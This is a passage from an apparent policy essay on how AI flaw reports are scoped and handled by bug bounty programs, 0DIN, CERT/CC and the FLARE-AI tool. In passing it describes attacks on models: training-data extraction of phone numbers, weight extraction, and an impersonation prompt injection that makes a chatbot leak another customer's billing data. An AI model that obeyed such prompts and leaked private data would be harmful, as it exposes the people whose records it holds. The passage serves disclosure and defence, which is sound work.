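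Good faith also needs a clearer definition. In its guidance on conventional security research, HackerOne advises people to clarify borderline conduct before they act, and tells both sides to look to common security practices if they disagree about good faith. Those practices offer little guidance on how many people's phone numbers a researcher may recover to demonstrate a vulnerability. Asking first is sensible, and it worked for the team that got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights. A less established researcher might fear that asking would draw attention to their account, or that a refusal would leave them worse off than not asking.

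*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. It also seeks to avoid a liability gap. This limit is reasonable because someone who extracts private records and posts them online shouldn't escape responsibility by calling it research.

Their larger proposal, independent audits with secure access to a company's internal information, would suit memorization particularly well, because an auditor with access to the training data could check whether a phone number was really in it. The auditor could keep sensitive details confidential by giving the company the full result and publishing a redacted one. But audits can't replace outside reports, because an auditor still needs some idea of which prompts to try.

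A company cannot authorize every kind of finding. An image model, for example, might reproduce child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. Sending the images to a bounty program could be as unlawful as publishing them. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave researchers guidance on such material.

### Unwanted findings and unknown channels

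An exclusion may also discourage researchers from reporting a problem if they take it to mean that the vendor doesn't want the report. In SiliconANGLE's article, Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium warned against reading OpenAI's exclusions this way. She argued that a company may be working on a category of problem internally, and that companies often limit scope so that they can follow up on every report they accept.

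Researchers have some reason to doubt that out-of-scope reports will get attention. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues told several vendors that hidden characters in text could mislead their language systems, but they received little response, and most of the vendors did not implement fixes at the time. This shows that vendors can neglect a report about a model, although it doesn't show that scope was the cause.

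A vendor can reduce the discouragement by naming another reporting channel, as OpenAI does for model content. It is less clear what happens to reports sent there. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive conventional bug reports and data scientists receive AI-related ones, and they call for research on which departments actually handle them. A finder who knew that a privacy engineer would read the report might be more willing to send it.

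This assumes that the researcher has found the rules. In their consultations for FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues learned that many researchers had not, and that even fewer knew about coordinators such as CISA. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The paper links this confusion to a poor reporting culture in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

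If a researcher posts a jailbreak because they can't find where to report it, widening the scope won't change their behavior, but a clearer reporting page might. Scope problems and hard-to-find channels are difficult to separate in practice, because complicated scope rules also make it harder to find the right channel. Longpre and colleagues note that Google's program distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them, and that more than one of OpenAI's channels may cover the same category.

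Of the 12 systems, nine had some pathway to publication, eight coordinated with other organizations and three accepted anonymous reports. These figures describe the systems' design and are weak evidence of how well they work. A pathway to publication may still depend on the company's consent, as it does at OpenAI. The consultation did not select participants at random. They came mostly from North America and Europe, and the researchers wanted advice on a reporting tool they were building, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of all finders are unaware of their options.

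### Taking the finding to a third party

0DIN, a program run by Mozilla, offers rewards for flaws in AI systems from any vendor and coordinates with the affected companies. It rates "Weights and Layers Disclosure" as Severe, higher than any other category on its list. The category includes extracting or deducing a model's parameters or architectural details. The final-layer attack seems to qualify under that wording, although 0DIN's own example involves breaking into the infrastructure that serves the model.

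It is harder to tell whether a functional copy made from a model's ordinary answers is in scope. 0DIN says that an attacker who obtains the weights can clone the model's performance, but it treats the clone as a consequence of the weights being disclosed. Someone who made a clone without obtaining any weights would have to argue that the result matters more than the method.

0DIN has no separate category for training data. It mentions training data under prompt injection, which it rates from Low to High and which can "leak training sources" or disclose sensitive data. In its example, a researcher poses as an administrator and gets a customer-support chatbot trained on private billing data to reveal another customer's transactions. The phone-number prompt might qualify as prompt injection if it worked in a similar way. A prompt that only asks ChatGPT to repeat a word would be less likely to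 qualify, because it contains no hidden instruction and impersonates nobody.

0DIN can't check a finding against the vendor's training data or weights, so it has to rely on the researcher's evidence or get the vendor's help. 0DIN's form also does not allow anonymous reports.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, helps researchers and vendors coordinate the disclosure of security flaws, including those in AI systems. Its form has up to 29 fields, 13 of them required, and includes a question about the reporter's publication plans. Longpre and colleagues credit the center's guide to coordinated disclosure with shaping practice across the security field.

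CERT/CC is most useful when a finding affects several companies. People who had found such flaws asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and often had to be sent to several systems. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same weakness. Someone who extracts text through a Microsoft product running an OpenAI model, for example, could ask CERT/CC to bring both companies into the discussion instead of guessing which one will accept responsibility.

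A coordinator can't make a vendor pay, offer safe harbor or even reply. The researcher who complained about Anthropic's silence on jailbreaks had worked with members of the institute's CERT group. CERT/CC's form is also for vulnerabilities, so a finding excluded by a vendor may again raise the question of whether it counts as one.

To make the first step easier, Longpre and colleagues also built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that accepts every kind of AI flaw. Reporters first say whether harm has already occurred, whether a malicious person could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. Later questions depend on these answers. Reporters must complete only six fields, and can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system does not keep a copy by default.

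This could save the phone-number researcher a good deal of work, but the vendors that receive the report still apply their own rules. Flaws are also still hard to classify, even if every one is accepted. The sample report on the final-layer attack labels it a real-world incident and lists the harm as a "privacy compromise", although the information belonged to OpenAI and the researchers had the company's permission. A triager who relied on those labels could easily send the report to the wrong team.

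### More private reports or more silence

The argument for wider scope is that companies would hear about more flaws before attackers do. Piao and colleagues cite research in which bounty programs increased the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than internal security work. Paying for extraction reports seems likely to have a similar effect, at least among bounty hunters.

An increase in private reports after a company widens its program's scope doesn't necessarily mean that fewer researchers publish without warning. A new report may come from someone who would otherwise have posted the finding online, but it may also come from someone who would have kept quiet or never looked. The company benefits in each case, but the wider scope changes the choice between reporting and publishing only in the first.

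The main practical objection to wider scope is that it would overwhelm the people who read reports. Suppose a new category brings in 1,000 reports, each takes half an hour to assess, and 2 percent are valid. The company would spend 500 hours to find 20 real flaws, or 25 hours per flaw. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that similar reports with slightly different prompts could flood a system, and suggested grouping reports by meaning instead of looking for exact duplicates. Google's suspension of its open-source program supports this concern.

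The concern is weaker for extraction than for false statements, because proving extraction takes more work. But phone numbers are easy to invent, and a language model can write a convincing report around each one. A company could reduce the work of reviewing these reports by requiring researchers to submit a method that recovers several records, then checking those records automatically against its training data. That would exclude the accidental discovery of one person's number, which might be better handled as a privacy complaint.

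The other objection is that companies would be buying silence. In TechTarget's article, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called OpenAI's 2023 confidentiality rule shortsighted and said the best researchers refuse non-disclosure agreements when payment isn't guaranteed. She also argued that the public should know about significant risks a company chooses not to fix. TechTarget adds that such agreements deprive researchers of credit and let vendors fix flaws without telling anyone.

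Moussouris's point applies especially to memorization, because a company may decide that retraining is too expensive and leave the private text in the model. If the company has paid for the report and can indefinitely withhold permission to publish it, the people whose data are at risk might never find out. Under a narrower scope that excluded memorization, the researcher would not be paid but could publish after 90 days.

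This objection concerns the terms attached to bounty payments. A company could pay for reports of extraction and still let researchers publish after a fixed period, even if it hadn't finished a repair. OpenAI already aims to authorize release within 90 days, and committing to that deadline would answer most of the criticism. It could keep an exception for details that would enable serious harm, such as a working biological jailbreak. With a firm deadline, it would probably be worthwhile to widen the scope to cover extraction methods that work repeatedly. The program might still receive more reports than the company can triage, which is a better reason for caution than any need for secrecy.

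None of these studies isolates the effect of scope. Piao and colleagues compared written policies, and they leave for future work both how a policy's design affects reporting and interviews or surveys of hunters about their experience with AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues likewise leave the effect of their tool on reporting rates for later research. The earlier research on bug hunters that Piao and colleagues review identifies slow responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback as common frustrations. These are problems with how companies handle reports, and they could discourage a second report even when the first was in scope.

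A useful study would compare a program that widened its scope with a similar one that did not. If R is the number of private reports about extraction in a year, the estimated effect is

(R_after − R_before) for the first program − (R_after − R_before) for the second.

Suppose reports to the first program rise from 10 to 30, while reports to the second rise from 10 to 18 because the subject has become popular. The estimate is 12 additional reports, not 20. To learn whether the additional reports had replaced any publications, researchers would need to make the same comparison for findings published without notice.

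The large vendors' recent changes would make it difficult to isolate the effect of scope on reporting. Google changed its categories, rewards and review panel together in October 2025, so any of these changes could have caused an increase in reports. OpenAI opened its safety program to several new kinds of finding at once. Neither company publishes a count of extraction reports, and nobody can count the researchers who read the rules and decided to work on something else.
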